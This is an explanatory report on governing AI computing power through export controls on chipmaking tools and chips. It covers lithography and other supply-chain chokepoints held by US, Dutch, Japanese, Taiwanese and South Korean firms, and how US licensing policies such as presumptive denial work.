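# Controlling the semiconductor supply chain to govern AI computing power: chokepoints, allied licensing and presumptive denial

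## Why chipmaking tools matter for control of AI computing power

An export control requires a firm to get its government's permission before selling a given product abroad. Since 2018 the United States has used such controls to keep China from buying the most advanced computer chips and from learning to make them. The Netherlands and Japan, whose firms build some of the machines that chip factories need, have adopted rules of their own. Much of the purpose is now to do with AI. Developers train and run large AI systems on tens of thousands of specialised chips at a time, so a government that decides where the chips go has some say over who can build the systems. Researchers call this "compute governance", where "compute" means computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) was the first full statement of the case for it.

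Most of the public debate has been about finished chips, especially Nvidia's. But chip factories, known as fabs, cannot make them without chipmaking tools, which official texts call semiconductor manufacturing equipment. These machines print circuit patterns on wafers, deposit and etch material, and clean and inspect the wafers. A few firms in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan build the best ones, and China cannot yet match them.

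### Why AI takes so many chips

To train a model, a developer feeds text, images or other data through a neural network in batches and adjusts the network after each one. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes. More compute reduces a model's error at its training task in a fairly regular way, which researchers describe with scaling laws. The error falls as a power of compute, so each further cut of, say, 10% requires multiplying compute by the same factor as the last, which soon gets expensive.

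*Trends in AI*, a regularly updated set of figures from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. Chip performance per dollar improves about 1.5-fold a year, while training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, so most of the growth comes from using more chips for longer. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that led the market in 2023.

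Running AI models takes more chips in total than training them, as Sastry and colleagues point out. The amount of compute used to run a model also affects what it can do. *More compute, more capability*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, found that AI agents' measured capability changed when researchers raised the limit on compute per task. A chip shortage may therefore show up first in running models. After the Chinese firm DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, it had to restrict access, presumably because it had too few chips to meet demand.

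*How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that, up to mid-2025, limits on chips had not seriously slowed the improvement of Chinese models. Better algorithms get more out of the same hardware, and some specialised systems need little hardware. According to Epoch AI, the compute used in the first and largest phase of training has also become a weaker guide to capability, as developers rely more on later training phases and on learning from other models' outputs. Chips probably limit how many large systems a country can train, and how widely it can run them, more than they limit how good its best model is.

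### Why hardware is easier to control than data or algorithms

Sastry and colleagues base their case on four properties of AI hardware. It is detectable, because a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling and needs an industrial building, a power connection and permits. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and a chip running one user's job cannot run another's at the same time. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and measure their speed. Finally, few firms make it. Data and algorithms are much harder to withhold, because anyone in any country can copy a published method at almost no cost. The US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

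Sastry and colleagues also grade each input to AI as high, medium or low on the four properties. Compute is the only input with any high grades, and it is high on all four. Data are low on detectability and concentration of supply, and algorithms are low on detectability and excludability. Talent is low only on quantifiability, since nobody has a good way to measure and compare researchers. The remaining grades are medium.

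The grades are judgements, but later work supports the claims that outsiders can detect and count compute. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks the largest sites from satellite images and permit records, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity the biggest developers use. Epoch AI is a research group with no inspection powers, so a government could presumably produce better figures.

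Smaller numbers of chips are harder to detect, and the outside of a building reveals little about the work inside. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, updated in December 2026, an Israeli security firm reportedly found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips in the networks of the state-owned China Telecom that October. US rules bar that chip from China. Thirty-two chips fit in a few servers, which satellites cannot detect.

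### From design file to AI processor

Nvidia is a fabless firm, which means it designs its AI processors and pays a foundry, a fab that works under contract, to make them. Its engineers lay out the circuit in electronic design automation (EDA) software. Another plant then uses an electron beam or a laser to write the pattern for each layer of the chip onto a plate called a photomask, or reticle. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) observes that each photomask serves only one design, which makes masks themselves a possible target for controls.

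The foundry starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 millimetres across. Li's *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* describes the cycle that follows. A deposition tool lays a thin film on the wafer. Another machine coats the film with photoresist, which changes chemically under light. The lithography machine then shines light through the mask, and lenses or mirrors shrink the pattern onto the resist. Once the foundry has washed away the altered resist, an etching tool cuts into the film beneath with gases or chemical baths. On some layers, an implanter fires ions into the silicon to change how it conducts, forming transistors, the switches that do the computing. The foundry then strips off the remaining resist, cleans and measures the wafer, and starts on the next layer.

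A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*, and each must line up with the others to within nanometres. Every wafer goes through the same kinds of machine repeatedly, so lacking one kind can hold up an entire production line. This is why policymakers are interested in chokepoints, which are inputs that advanced chips require and that the restricted country cannot yet make at comparable quality and volume.

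Lithography machines are the best-known chipmaking tools. They determine how small the transistors can be, and those that print the finest features use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, told a congressional subcommittee that a laser in an EUV machine strikes falling droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning the tin into plasma that gives off the light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines. Fabs use them for the most demanding layers and print the rest with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the best of which are immersion models that hold water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. A fab without an EUV machine can print a layer in several passes on an immersion DUV machine to make finer features than a single pass allows. This technique, called multi-patterning, works but adds steps and more chances of error.

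The industry labels each generation of manufacturing process, or node, with a length such as 7 or 5 nanometres. The number no longer matches the size of any feature on the chip, but a smaller number still means a more advanced process. US rules treat processors at 14 or 16 nanometres and below as advanced; older generations count as mature.

Finally, a diamond saw cuts the wafer into separate dies, and a packaging plant mounts each die on a base that connects it to the rest of the computer. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the logic die so that data can move between them fast enough. South Korean firms make most of it. A country could make plenty of good logic dies and still have few AI processors if it lacked enough memory or packaging capacity. In April 2026, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party described TSMC's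 advanced packaging lines as heavily bottlenecked and reported that all three major HBM suppliers expected demand to exceed supply that year.

### Withholding chips, fab access or tools

A government that wants to limit another country's AI computing power can intervene at several points along this path. The most direct option is to ban sales of finished chips, which takes effect with the next order. But chips are small and valuable, which makes them attractive to smuggle, and customers can also use them remotely without possessing them. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was using a cloud company to deploy about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia. The US government did not announce controls on data centres that offer such remote access until November 2026.

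Access to a foreign fab is another point of control. Huawei designs good chips and used to have TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, make them. In 2020 the United States extended its export rules to any firm that used US technology, software or equipment to produce chips for Huawei. Cutting off access to a foundry also works quickly, provided the foundry knows whose chips it is making. In October 2024 researchers found that TSMC had made a key component of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, TSMC had produced nearly three million of these components for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm that ordered them as its own and diverted them to Huawei.

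Both measures become ineffective once the country can make comparable chips at home, which controls on tools are meant to prevent. McGuire calls tool controls the foundation of the other controls because the US can regulate sales of AI chips to China only as long as China cannot make such chips itself. Tools make up 70 to 80 per cent of the capital cost of an advanced fab, so a country cannot easily build one without them.

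The effect is slow because installed tools keep working. Khan expected that imported machines could take years to fall into disrepair, whereas a fab cut off from photoresist, which it consumes during production, would lose capacity sooner. China bought heavily before and between rounds of controls. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, count several hundred DUV machines there and judge it almost certain that the fleet can print millions of high-end logic dies in 2026. Refusing a sale today doesn't affect those machines, but it limits the fabs that China can equip two or five years from now.

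How long the effect of withholding a chipmaking machine lasts depends on how hard the machine is to copy. ASML needed 17 years and €6 billion of research to bring EUV to market, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Chinese engineers have built an EUV prototype, and the chipmaker SMIC is reported to have tested a Chinese immersion DUV machine. But CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, cautions that lithography tools take years to go from working model to commercial use, and that fabs find it hard to bring new tools into production. Khan estimated in 2021 that China would need at least a decade to develop commercial EUV tools, which is consistent with the record so far. The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, and the House Select Committee on the CCP says that China still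 cannot make 5-nanometre chips at scale.

Tools are also harder to smuggle than chips because they are room-sized and fragile, and the supplier usually helps to install them. Khan knew of no case in which a Chinese buyer had diverted one, but in February 2026 the US toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over 56 unlawful shipments to SMIC through a South Korean subsidiary. Suppliers keep some control after a sale through servicing, which covers installation, calibration, repair, updates and spare parts. McGuire doubts that China could keep its DUV machines running without ASML's engineers, but the Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Chinese fabs were upgrading older ASML machines with second-hand parts and outside technicians.

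Countries can control chipmaking tools without banning chip sales. Khan proposed that if China had to keep importing advanced chips, the allies could sell them freely for civilian purposes and refuse sales only to military buyers or for uses that violate human rights.

### The parts of an export control

A US company that wants to ship an etching machine to a fab in Shanghai may need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. If the machine is on BIS's Commerce Control List of sensitive items and the entry applies to all of China, the company needs a licence whoever the buyer is. This is called a countrywide control. If the machine is not on that list, the company may still need a licence because the buyer is on the Entity List, which names firms that BIS considers a risk to US security or foreign policy. If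 neither list applies, the intended use can still trigger the requirement, for example when the seller knows that the fab will use the machine to make advanced chips.

End-user and end-use controls, which restrict sales to particular buyers or for particular uses, block less trade than a countrywide control, but regulators need to know more about who is buying and why. BIS has had trouble inspecting buyers in China, the Congressional Research Service reports, and some Chinese firms have restructured or used other companies to get around the Entity List.

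US law can apply to chipmaking tools made in other countries. The foreign direct product rule covers goods that a foreign firm makes with US technology, software or equipment, so a Japanese toolmaker may need a licence from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to ship to China. The de minimis rule covers foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled US parts. Japan and the Netherlands also review export licence applications under their own laws.

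When an export needs a licence, the seller must apply, and officials judge the application under a licensing policy. Under case-by-case review, they decide each application on its facts. Under a presumption of denial, or presumptive denial, they refuse unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve. The choice of policy can matter more than which items need a licence. Khan found in 2021 that officials typically approved tool exports under case-by-case review, and that the controls had little effect as a result. In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved Nvidia's H200 and similar AI chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for sales to China. Sellers still needed a licence, but by May, according to the Congressional Research Service, BIS had reportedly approved sales to ten Chinese firms. A presumption of denial is not a ban, since BIS has granted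 licences under that policy too.

Congress is considering whether to push allies towards stricter rules on chipmaking tools. The MATCH Act, introduced in both chambers in April 2026, would ban selling or servicing critical tools for advanced Chinese fabs, according to CNAS (2026). An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June would have US agencies ask allied supplier countries for a "licensing policy of presumption of denial" towards key fabs. The five largest toolmakers, which are American, Dutch and Japanese, sold $38 billion of equipment to Chinese firms in 2024. These proposals raise the questions of when allied governments should refuse licences by default, and how much of that trade and of one another's goodwill they should risk losing by doing so.

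## Which countries and firms hold the essential steps in chipmaking

A government can refuse licences only for goods that its export laws cover, and a refusal achieves little if the buyer can order the same goods elsewhere. The allies' joint leverage therefore depends on which firms supply each step of chipmaking and how soon China could replace them. Dutch, Japanese and American firms supply most of the tools. Taiwanese and South Korean firms matter mainly for the chips they make with those tools, so their governments' leverage is mainly over chips rather than tools.

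### A test for a chokepoint

Market share is the simplest measure. *Dutch semiconductor interests in Asia* (Lammertink, de Feijter and colleagues, 2023) cites a European Parliament briefing that counted 50 choke points in the chip supply chain, defined as steps at which one region has more than 65% of the world market.

The market-share threshold does not always identify the essential steps. Japanese firms met it for wafer handlers, with 88% of the market in about 2021 according to Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, but these machines are fairly simple and firms in five other countries, including China, make them. American firms fall short of it for dry etching tools, with 59% of the market, but no fab can make advanced chips without these tools, and most of those not made by American firms come from Japan.

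A more useful test is whether advanced chips require the input, China lacks a comparable product in volume, few countries supply it, and it is slow to copy. (The MATCH Act would write its own definition into US law.) The number of supplying countries matters because each government has to agree to the control. By Khan's count, two governments could control the most advanced lithography machines, but controlling some kinds of inspection tool might require six or seven. How long an input takes to copy determines how long a control on it will last.

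A country can run AI on older chips if it is willing to buy more of them and pay for the electricity, so its need for advanced chips depends partly on cost. Khan estimated in 2021 that computing on the best chips above 16 nanometres cost about five times as much as on 5-nanometre chips, then the most advanced. For a country that could make all chips less advanced than 5 nanometres, computing cost less than twice as much. The cost gap has presumably grown since, because TSMC now makes chips at 2 nanometres.

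The newest market shares for most tools are from 2024. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calculated them from revenue that companies reported to the consultancy TechInsights. They lag behind what firms can do because a new machine may take years to earn much revenue. They also cover the whole world market, and Chinese toolmakers do better at home. Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* puts local firms' share of China's equipment market at 23.2% in 2025.

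A firm's listed nationality can also be misleading. ETO, the CSET project that publishes the underlying data, assigns each firm to the country where its ultimate parent is headquartered. It therefore counts Mattson Technology as Chinese, because Beijing E-Town, a Chinese investor, has owned the firm since 2016. Mattson operates in the United States, and Lin lists it among American suppliers. In ETO's data, it accounts for most of China's 35% share of dry stripping tools, which remove used photoresist.

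The table's 2024 shares come from CSET and its 2021 shares from Lin. The figure for immersion machines comes from the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

| Step | Main firms | Countries and shares | Chinese substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands 100% | Prototype only |
| Immersion DUV lithography | ASML, Nikon | Netherlands 98.7%, Japan most of the rest | Aishengna, first machines in fab tests |
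| Coating and developing for EUV and immersion DUV | Tokyo Electron, Screen | Japan 96% (2021) | Less advanced models |
| Dry etching | Lam Research, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron | US 59%, Japan 29% (2024) | Naura and AMEC, 11% |
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, ASM International | US 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11% (2024) | Naura, Piotech and AMEC, 7% |
| Polishing | Applied Materials, Ebara | US 60% (2024) | Hwatsing, almost 11% in 2023 |
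| Inspection and measurement | KLA, Applied Materials, Hitachi, ASML | US leads | Some models, improving steadily |
| Advanced photomasks | Tekscend, Dai Nippon Printing, Photronics | Japan 53%, US 40%, Taiwan 7% (2021) | Mostly masks for mature chips |
| Photoresist for DUV | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu | Japan leads, then US and South Korea | Below 1% for the main DUV types |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | US 96% (2021) | Partial sets of tools |
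| Advanced logic fabrication | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, US | SMIC, at 7 nanometres |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, US | CXMT, at an earlier stage |

### How the lithography machines work

Lithography is the step at which China is furthest behind. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 gives the formula that sets the limit on how fine a pattern these machines can print, known as the Rayleigh criterion:

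CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest feature the machine can print. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather and focus. Engineers can lower the factor k₁ by refining the optics and the process, but not below 0.25 in a single exposure. A firm that wants finer features must therefore shorten the wavelength, widen the aperture or lower k₁.

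In an immersion DUV machine, an argon fluoride laser produces light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. When air fills the gap between the lens and the wafer, the numerical aperture cannot exceed 1, and the best dry machines reach about 0.93. Water has a refractive index of about 1.44 at this wavelength, compared with about 1 for air, so a thin layer of it under the lens raises the aperture to about 1.35. If the process factor k₁ is 0.3, the smallest feature shrinks from 62 nanometres to 43. The machine must keep the water free of bubbles and leave no drops behind while the wafer moves back and forth at high speed under the lens.

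SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips without EUV by using multi-patterning, which forms a layer's pattern in several passes. Each pass must line up with the one before to within a few nanometres. ASML measures edge placement error, the distance between where a feature's edge should be and where it is. Misalignment between passes and variation in the width of the printed lines both add to this error, and a large enough error ruins the chip.

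EUV machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Even the mask is a mirror. A curved mirror called the collector gathers light from the tin plasma. Other mirrors shape the beam, direct it at the mask and shrink the reflected pattern onto the wafer. Each mirror absorbs roughly a third of the light that reaches it, so little reaches the wafer and the source has to be very powerful. With k₁ again at 0.3 and an aperture of 0.33, the smallest feature is about 12 nanometres. ASML's newest models have an aperture of 0.55, which reduces the smallest feature to about 7 nanometres. The company expects them to start supporting high-volume production in 2027.

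One EUV exposure can replace several immersion exposures and their masks. Speed also matters because fabs earn revenue per wafer, and ASML's main EUV model prints 220 wafers an hour. An EUV machine costs more than $200 million and an immersion machine close to $90 million, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*.

EUV meets every part of the test because ASML has no rival and forecasters expect China to need a decade or more to turn its prototype into a commercial machine. But Khan's cost estimates suggest that withholding EUV alone has a modest effect, because a country with immersion DUV machines can still make chips at 7 nanometres. Immersion DUV therefore matters more to how many AI chips China can make today. Ball (2025) told a congressional subcommittee in *Export Control Loopholes* that ASML immersion machines print every chip Huawei makes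 and all of China's high-bandwidth memory.

Immersion DUV is also the weaker chokepoint. Nikon makes these machines too, so Japan has to take part in any control. By July 2026, the state-owned firm Shanghai Aishengna had delivered its first five immersion machines to Chinese chipmakers for testing, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). ASML shipped 131 in 2025, as Sterling reports in *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*. Analysts at the bank UBS expect China to make immersion machines in high volume within two to five years, TNW reports, while the AI Futures Project expects large-scale use of Chinese machines that can print 7-nanometre chips in the mid-2030s. The second milestone is more demanding, which probably explains part of the gap between the estimates.

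### Chokepoints inside the machines

ASML designs and assembles its machines, but suppliers do much of the difficult work. The company has 5,100 suppliers, and an EUV machine contains more than 100,000 components. All the lenses, mirrors, illuminators and collectors come from one German company, Carl Zeiss SMT, according to a summary of ASML's annual report on longform.social. Another German company, Trumpf, makes the lasers that strike the tin. The light sources come from Cymer, a Californian company that ASML bought in 2013.

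Germany has no noticeable share of the market for finished lithography machines, but ASML could not build any without German optics. Khan therefore recommended in 2021 that Germany and the United States control exports of the mirrors, laser amplifiers and light sources used in EUV machines. If only whole machines were controlled, Chinese engineers would be free to buy the parts that are hardest to make and assemble their own machines.

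Private contracts already block some of these sales. ASML forbids its core suppliers to sell EUV components to anyone else, and it owns 24.9% of Carl Zeiss SMT, which makes EUV optics exclusively for ASML. But the AI Futures Project notes that China's EUV prototype reportedly contains parts from older ASML machines and parts that intermediaries bought second-hand from ASML's suppliers. About 95% of the machines ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, and owners often resell them, so such parts should remain available for a long time.

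Etching and deposition tools also depend on critical components. An electrostatic chuck is a plate that uses electric charge to hold the wafer flat while the tool heats, cools or etches it. A radio-frequency generator supplies the power that turns gas into plasma. If the chuck is slightly warmer on one side, or the power fluctuates, the tool cuts deeper in some places than in others. Japanese ceramics firms such as Kyocera and NGK make many of the chucks, and two American companies, MKS and Advanced Energy, are leading suppliers of the generators. Chinese etching machines may still need imported parts like these, so China's 11% share of the market may overstate its independence.

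Components are harder to control than complete tools because they are smaller, cheaper and easier to resell, and some have uses outside chipmaking. US rules from October 2022 cover components and technical advice as well as machines. But Ball testified three years later that American and allied firms could still sell China many specialised components, including some used in EUV machines.

China also holds a component chokepoint, because ASML's machines contain magnets made with rare earths, a group of metals whose supply China dominates. ASML began preparing for Chinese export restrictions in early 2024. China imposed them in 2025, then suspended them for a year under a trade agreement with the United States. ASML reported no material effect on its customers.

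### Why the know-how is hard to move

Much of what a firm needs to know about EUV is public. The AI Futures Project points out that Chinese engineers can read decades of research and avoid ASML's dead ends, such as its early attempt to make the plasma from xenon. But published research leaves out tacit knowledge, the skills engineers acquire by building and running machines and cannot fully write down. When CSET surveyed seven industry experts in 2021, they rated people with technical know-how as China's most important bottleneck in chipmaking tools.

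Tacit knowledge moves when people change jobs. Sources in China's EUV project told Reuters that the prototype would have been nearly impossible without former ASML employees. SMIC became a serious competitor after it hired Liang Mong Song, formerly of TSMC and Samsung, and engineers he brought with him. Export controls on machines don't prevent such hiring, and employers struggle to enforce contracts once former employees are in China.

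Toolmakers also learn from their customers. By 2006 ASML had EUV machines that could be called pre-commercial, but chipmakers did not use EUV in commercial production until 2019. Intel, Samsung and TSMC invested in ASML to keep the work going, and the TSMC manager responsible for EUV described TSMC and ASML as "one team". A fault in a wafer may come from the lithography machine, the photoresist or some later step. To find out which, engineers need data from a fab that processes thousands of wafers. TrendForce's *ASML EUV Dominance & China's Semiconductor Equipment Push* (2025) argues that this flow of production data, together with the supply chain, is a bigger barrier for China than copying the equipment.

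The Straits Times (2026), in *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools*, quotes JP Morgan analysts making a similar point about the new Chinese immersion machines. They wrote that a few working machines are a long way from mass production, which depends on alignment, speed, reliability and the share of usable chips over thousands of wafers. Chinese toolmakers used to have few chances to improve on these measures, because fabs bought from ASML whenever they could. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had dared to switch on a domestic lithography machine in its fab.

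Finally, many of these markets are too small to reward a second firm. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains why Dutch and Japanese companies had mostly stopped challenging American ones in the types of tool that the Americans dominated. A challenger would have had to spend billions or even tens of billions of dollars on research to win a small and unprofitable share, while the leader could spread its research costs over nearly all the world's sales.

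Export controls can remove the barrier of market size, because they shut the leading supplier out of China and leave that market open to the next one. CSIS estimated in 2023 that China would probably need decades to replace the lost American tools on its own, but might need only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. A Chinese entrant has the same opening, as well as state funding that reduces its need for early profits. Sanne van der Lugt, a researcher at the Leiden Asia Center, told Sterling that the controls had "created a business case for Chinese lithography". Controls thus weaken the market-size barrier more than any other barrier to a second entrant. They do much less to help a newcomer acquire skill or a network of suppliers.

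### Japan's tools and materials

Japan used to lead in lithography, but ASML overtook Nikon and Canon by improving the speed and yield of its machines over two decades. Japan's share of the lithography market was 17% in 2024, mostly from older types of machine. Nikon matters to a joint policy chiefly because it could sell immersion machines to China if the Netherlands stopped such sales and Japan did not.

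Japan's strongest position is in the machines that work alongside the lithography scanner. A coater/developer, which the industry calls a track, spreads photoresist over the wafer before exposure and bakes and develops it afterwards. The film must be extremely even because variations in thickness change the width of the printed lines. Tokyo Electron and Screen, both Japanese, make the tracks that EUV and immersion machines need. Chinese, German and South Korean firms make only less advanced ones. The Japanese government could therefore delay a new Chinese production line on its own, even if China obtained the lithography machines.

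Photoresist also meets the test. Each type suits a particular wavelength and process, so officials can restrict the advanced ones without touching the rest. The AI Futures Project puts Chinese producers' share below 1% even for the resists used with the two main kinds of DUV laser, and says that Chinese work on EUV resists has barely begun. *External challenges catalyzing semiconductor supply chain self-sufficiency* (Ma, 2026), published in the state-owned China Daily, reports "significant progress," citing sources at Chinese chipmakers. That may be true of development, but the claim concerns production potential and gives little indication of fabs' resist purchases.

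The machines that write photomasks are harder to replace than the masks themselves. In about 2021, two Japanese firms, JEOL and NuFlare, had 91% of the market for electron-beam writers, and Sweden's Mycronic had 97% of the market for laser writers. A country without these machines would struggle to produce its own advanced masks. Electron-beam writers can also draw patterns directly on wafers. Khan wanted to control them separately because this method, though far too slow for mass production, is adequate for small batches, such as chips for weapons.

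Wafers are a weaker chokepoint. Shin-Etsu and Sumco, both Japanese, are the largest suppliers, but firms in Taiwan, Germany, South Korea and China also make wafers. Lin describes the furnaces that grow silicon crystals and the tools that slice them as fairly simple, so the leading suppliers may not keep their high market shares once customers have reason to look elsewhere.

### American tools and design software

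US firms lead in most of the steps that follow lithography. Lam Research and Applied Materials make etching and deposition tools, and KLA specialises in inspection, which finds defects and checks whether each layer matches the design. Applied Materials also leads in polishing tools, which flatten the wafer dozens of times during production. In its October 2022 rules, the US government listed 11 types of advanced equipment that it believed had no foreign substitute.

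The strength of the American position varies by type of tool. In about 2021, Applied Materials and Lam supplied the entire market for electrochemical coating tools, which deposit the copper wiring in a chip. They also had 84% of the market for tools that etch conductors, the parts of a chip that carry current. For tools that etch insulators, Japan's Tokyo Electron led with 60%, against 36% for Lam. If only the US banned sales of etching tools to China, China could still buy much of what it wanted from Tokyo Electron. Japan would therefore have to join any control on etching tools for it to be effective, and the Netherlands would also have to join controls on some deposition tools because of the Dutch company ASM International.

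Chinese firms have gained the most in etching and deposition tools. Naura ranked fifth in the world by equipment sales in 2025, according to China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026). But China's progress has been uneven. CSET found that by 2024 it had about 10% of the market for physical vapour deposition, which coats wafers with metal, but less than 1% in atomic layer deposition, which builds up films one layer of atoms at a time and is essential for the most advanced chips. A control on all deposition tools would therefore cover both a real chokepoint and products that China can increasingly replace. Controls on etching and deposition tools are also harder to limit to advanced chips than controls on lithography, because fabs use many of the same machines for both mature and advanced chips.

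CSIS's *Mapping the Semiconductor Supply Chain* says that only US firms offer the full range of software needed to design cutting-edge chips. The three largest suppliers are Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, which operates in the United States but has a German parent. Software is far easier to copy and move than a machine, so Lin expects design to be harder to control over the long term. Design software meets the parts of the test on suppliers and necessity, but refusing a licence might do little to stop a determined user. Refusal would do more to block updates, which designers need whenever a fab introduces a new process.

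### Taiwan and South Korea's hold on chips and memory

Taiwan and South Korea make few of the tools in the table. Taiwanese firms supply some ion implanters and photomasks, and South Korean firms some photoresist and inspection equipment, but neither country could stop China from equipping a fab. Their leverage comes from the chips that TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix make.

TSMC began making 7-nanometre chips in 2018, and 7 nanometres is still the most advanced process China uses at scale. Engineers design a chip around its foundry's process design kit, a set of files describing what the fab can print and how the resulting circuits behave. A Chinese designer that loses access to TSMC and moves to SMIC therefore has to redo much of the work for a less advanced process. Design software also has to match the process, so Khan suggested that Taiwanese, South Korean and American fabs could slow the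 development of Chinese design software by withholding these kits from the firms that write it.

Taiwan's position in packaging is harder to judge. TSMC's capacity for joining AI processors to their memory is in short supply, but China had four of the world's ten largest contract packaging firms by revenue in 2024, though they mostly do simpler work. American companies held 65% of the market for advanced packaging tools that year and Chinese companies 7%, so tool controls could slow China here too.

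High-bandwidth memory gives South Korea its strongest claim to a chokepoint. To make it, a manufacturer thins several memory dies, runs thousands of vertical connections through them and bonds them into a stack. One bad die can spoil the whole stack, so a producer with mediocre yields loses much of its output. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's supply, and the American firm Micron makes most of the rest. CXMT, the main Chinese memory maker, is expanding fast but cannot use EUV, which its foreign rivals have begun to use more widely in memory production.

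Taiwan and South Korea can reduce China's supply of AI processors within months by refusing to sell it memory or foundry services. They cannot stop China from building its own capacity, and their own firms depend on the toolmaking countries. Every advanced fab in Taiwan and South Korea uses Dutch lithography machines and American etching or deposition tools. The US government used this dependence in October 2022, when it restricted tool sales to China and so required Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers to get its permission to keep equipping their fabs there. It gave them one-year authorisations and then discussed capping how advanced those fabs could become.

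The toolmakers need these chipmakers too, as customers and development partners. When a fab tries out a new supplier's machine, the supplier gets production data it can't get any other way. TSMC has given this help to the Chinese company AMEC, which, according to Lin, has made etching tools for TSMC's 7- and 5-nanometre processes, though not for the finest features. TSMC's and Samsung's purchasing decisions can therefore affect how quickly Chinese toolmakers improve, and an export licence for a chip or a machine would not cover those decisions.

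## How presumptive denial works, and the arguments for and against it

A government can tighten or loosen an export control without changing which goods need a licence, by changing how officials judge the applications.

### From presumed approval to outright refusal

Licence review policies differ mainly in who has to make the case. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the licence unless someone in government argues against it. Case-by-case review favours neither side, and a presumption of denial puts the burden on the applicant. Under a policy of denial, there is little point in applying. For example, *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), sets a policy of denial for spacecraft parts bound for China.

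US export rules long included a presumption of approval for civil buyers in China who wanted controlled goods for civil uses (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2020). By August 2021, officials were approving more than 95% of requests to send China technology controlled on national security grounds, according to a report by the Republican majority of the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

Sales to chip fabs now face stricter terms, set mainly by the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.23 “Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. A Chinese-owned fab that makes advanced chips faces a presumption of denial. A fab in China gets a presumption of approval if its owner is headquartered in the United States or an allied country and no Chinese company holds a majority stake. Officials review applications case by case, even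 for an advanced Chinese fab, if a foreign tool does the same job and is not subject to the licence requirement. If an ally leaves a tool uncontrolled, American policy on that tool can therefore soften too.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee found that neither the US export control statute nor the regulations define "presumption of denial". In one case, a company on the Entity List for its part in repression in Xinjiang wanted a controlled product. Officials from Commerce and Defense argued for approval because the product had no link to the reason for the listing. The State Department objected, but the sale went ahead. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS also approved licences worth $60 billion for sales to Huawei and $40 billion for sales to SMIC, both on the Entity List. For both companies the presumption covered only some products, so these totals are limited evidence of how officials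 applied it. In October 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service, BIS clarified that officials can still consider and approve individual cases under a presumption of denial. The committee's majority wanted a definition under which officials would refuse licences "essentially in every instance", which would bring the policy close to a ban.

Officials from the Departments of Defense, Energy and State can review applications alongside BIS. If they disagree, the application goes to an Operating Committee chaired by a BIS official. The other departments advise the chair, who makes the decision and can overrule the majority, except in cases involving two kinds of aerospace technology. A department that objects has five days to appeal to a panel of assistant secretaries, who vote. Further appeals go to cabinet members and then to the president. In the 2021 fiscal year, less than 1%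 of some 41,000 applications reached the Operating Committee. In 2019 the committee decided 179 applications without a consensus. It approved 123 of them, and 23 of the 179 decisions went against the majority. In disputed cases, BIS therefore decides how strictly to apply a presumption of denial, unless another department appeals.

### What changed for AI chips in January 2026

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) eased its policy on the H200 and similar chips by changing how officials judge applications to sell them to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made only this change and left the control list as it was. The new policy covers chips below set limits on processing power and memory bandwidth, including the H200 and AMD's MI325X.

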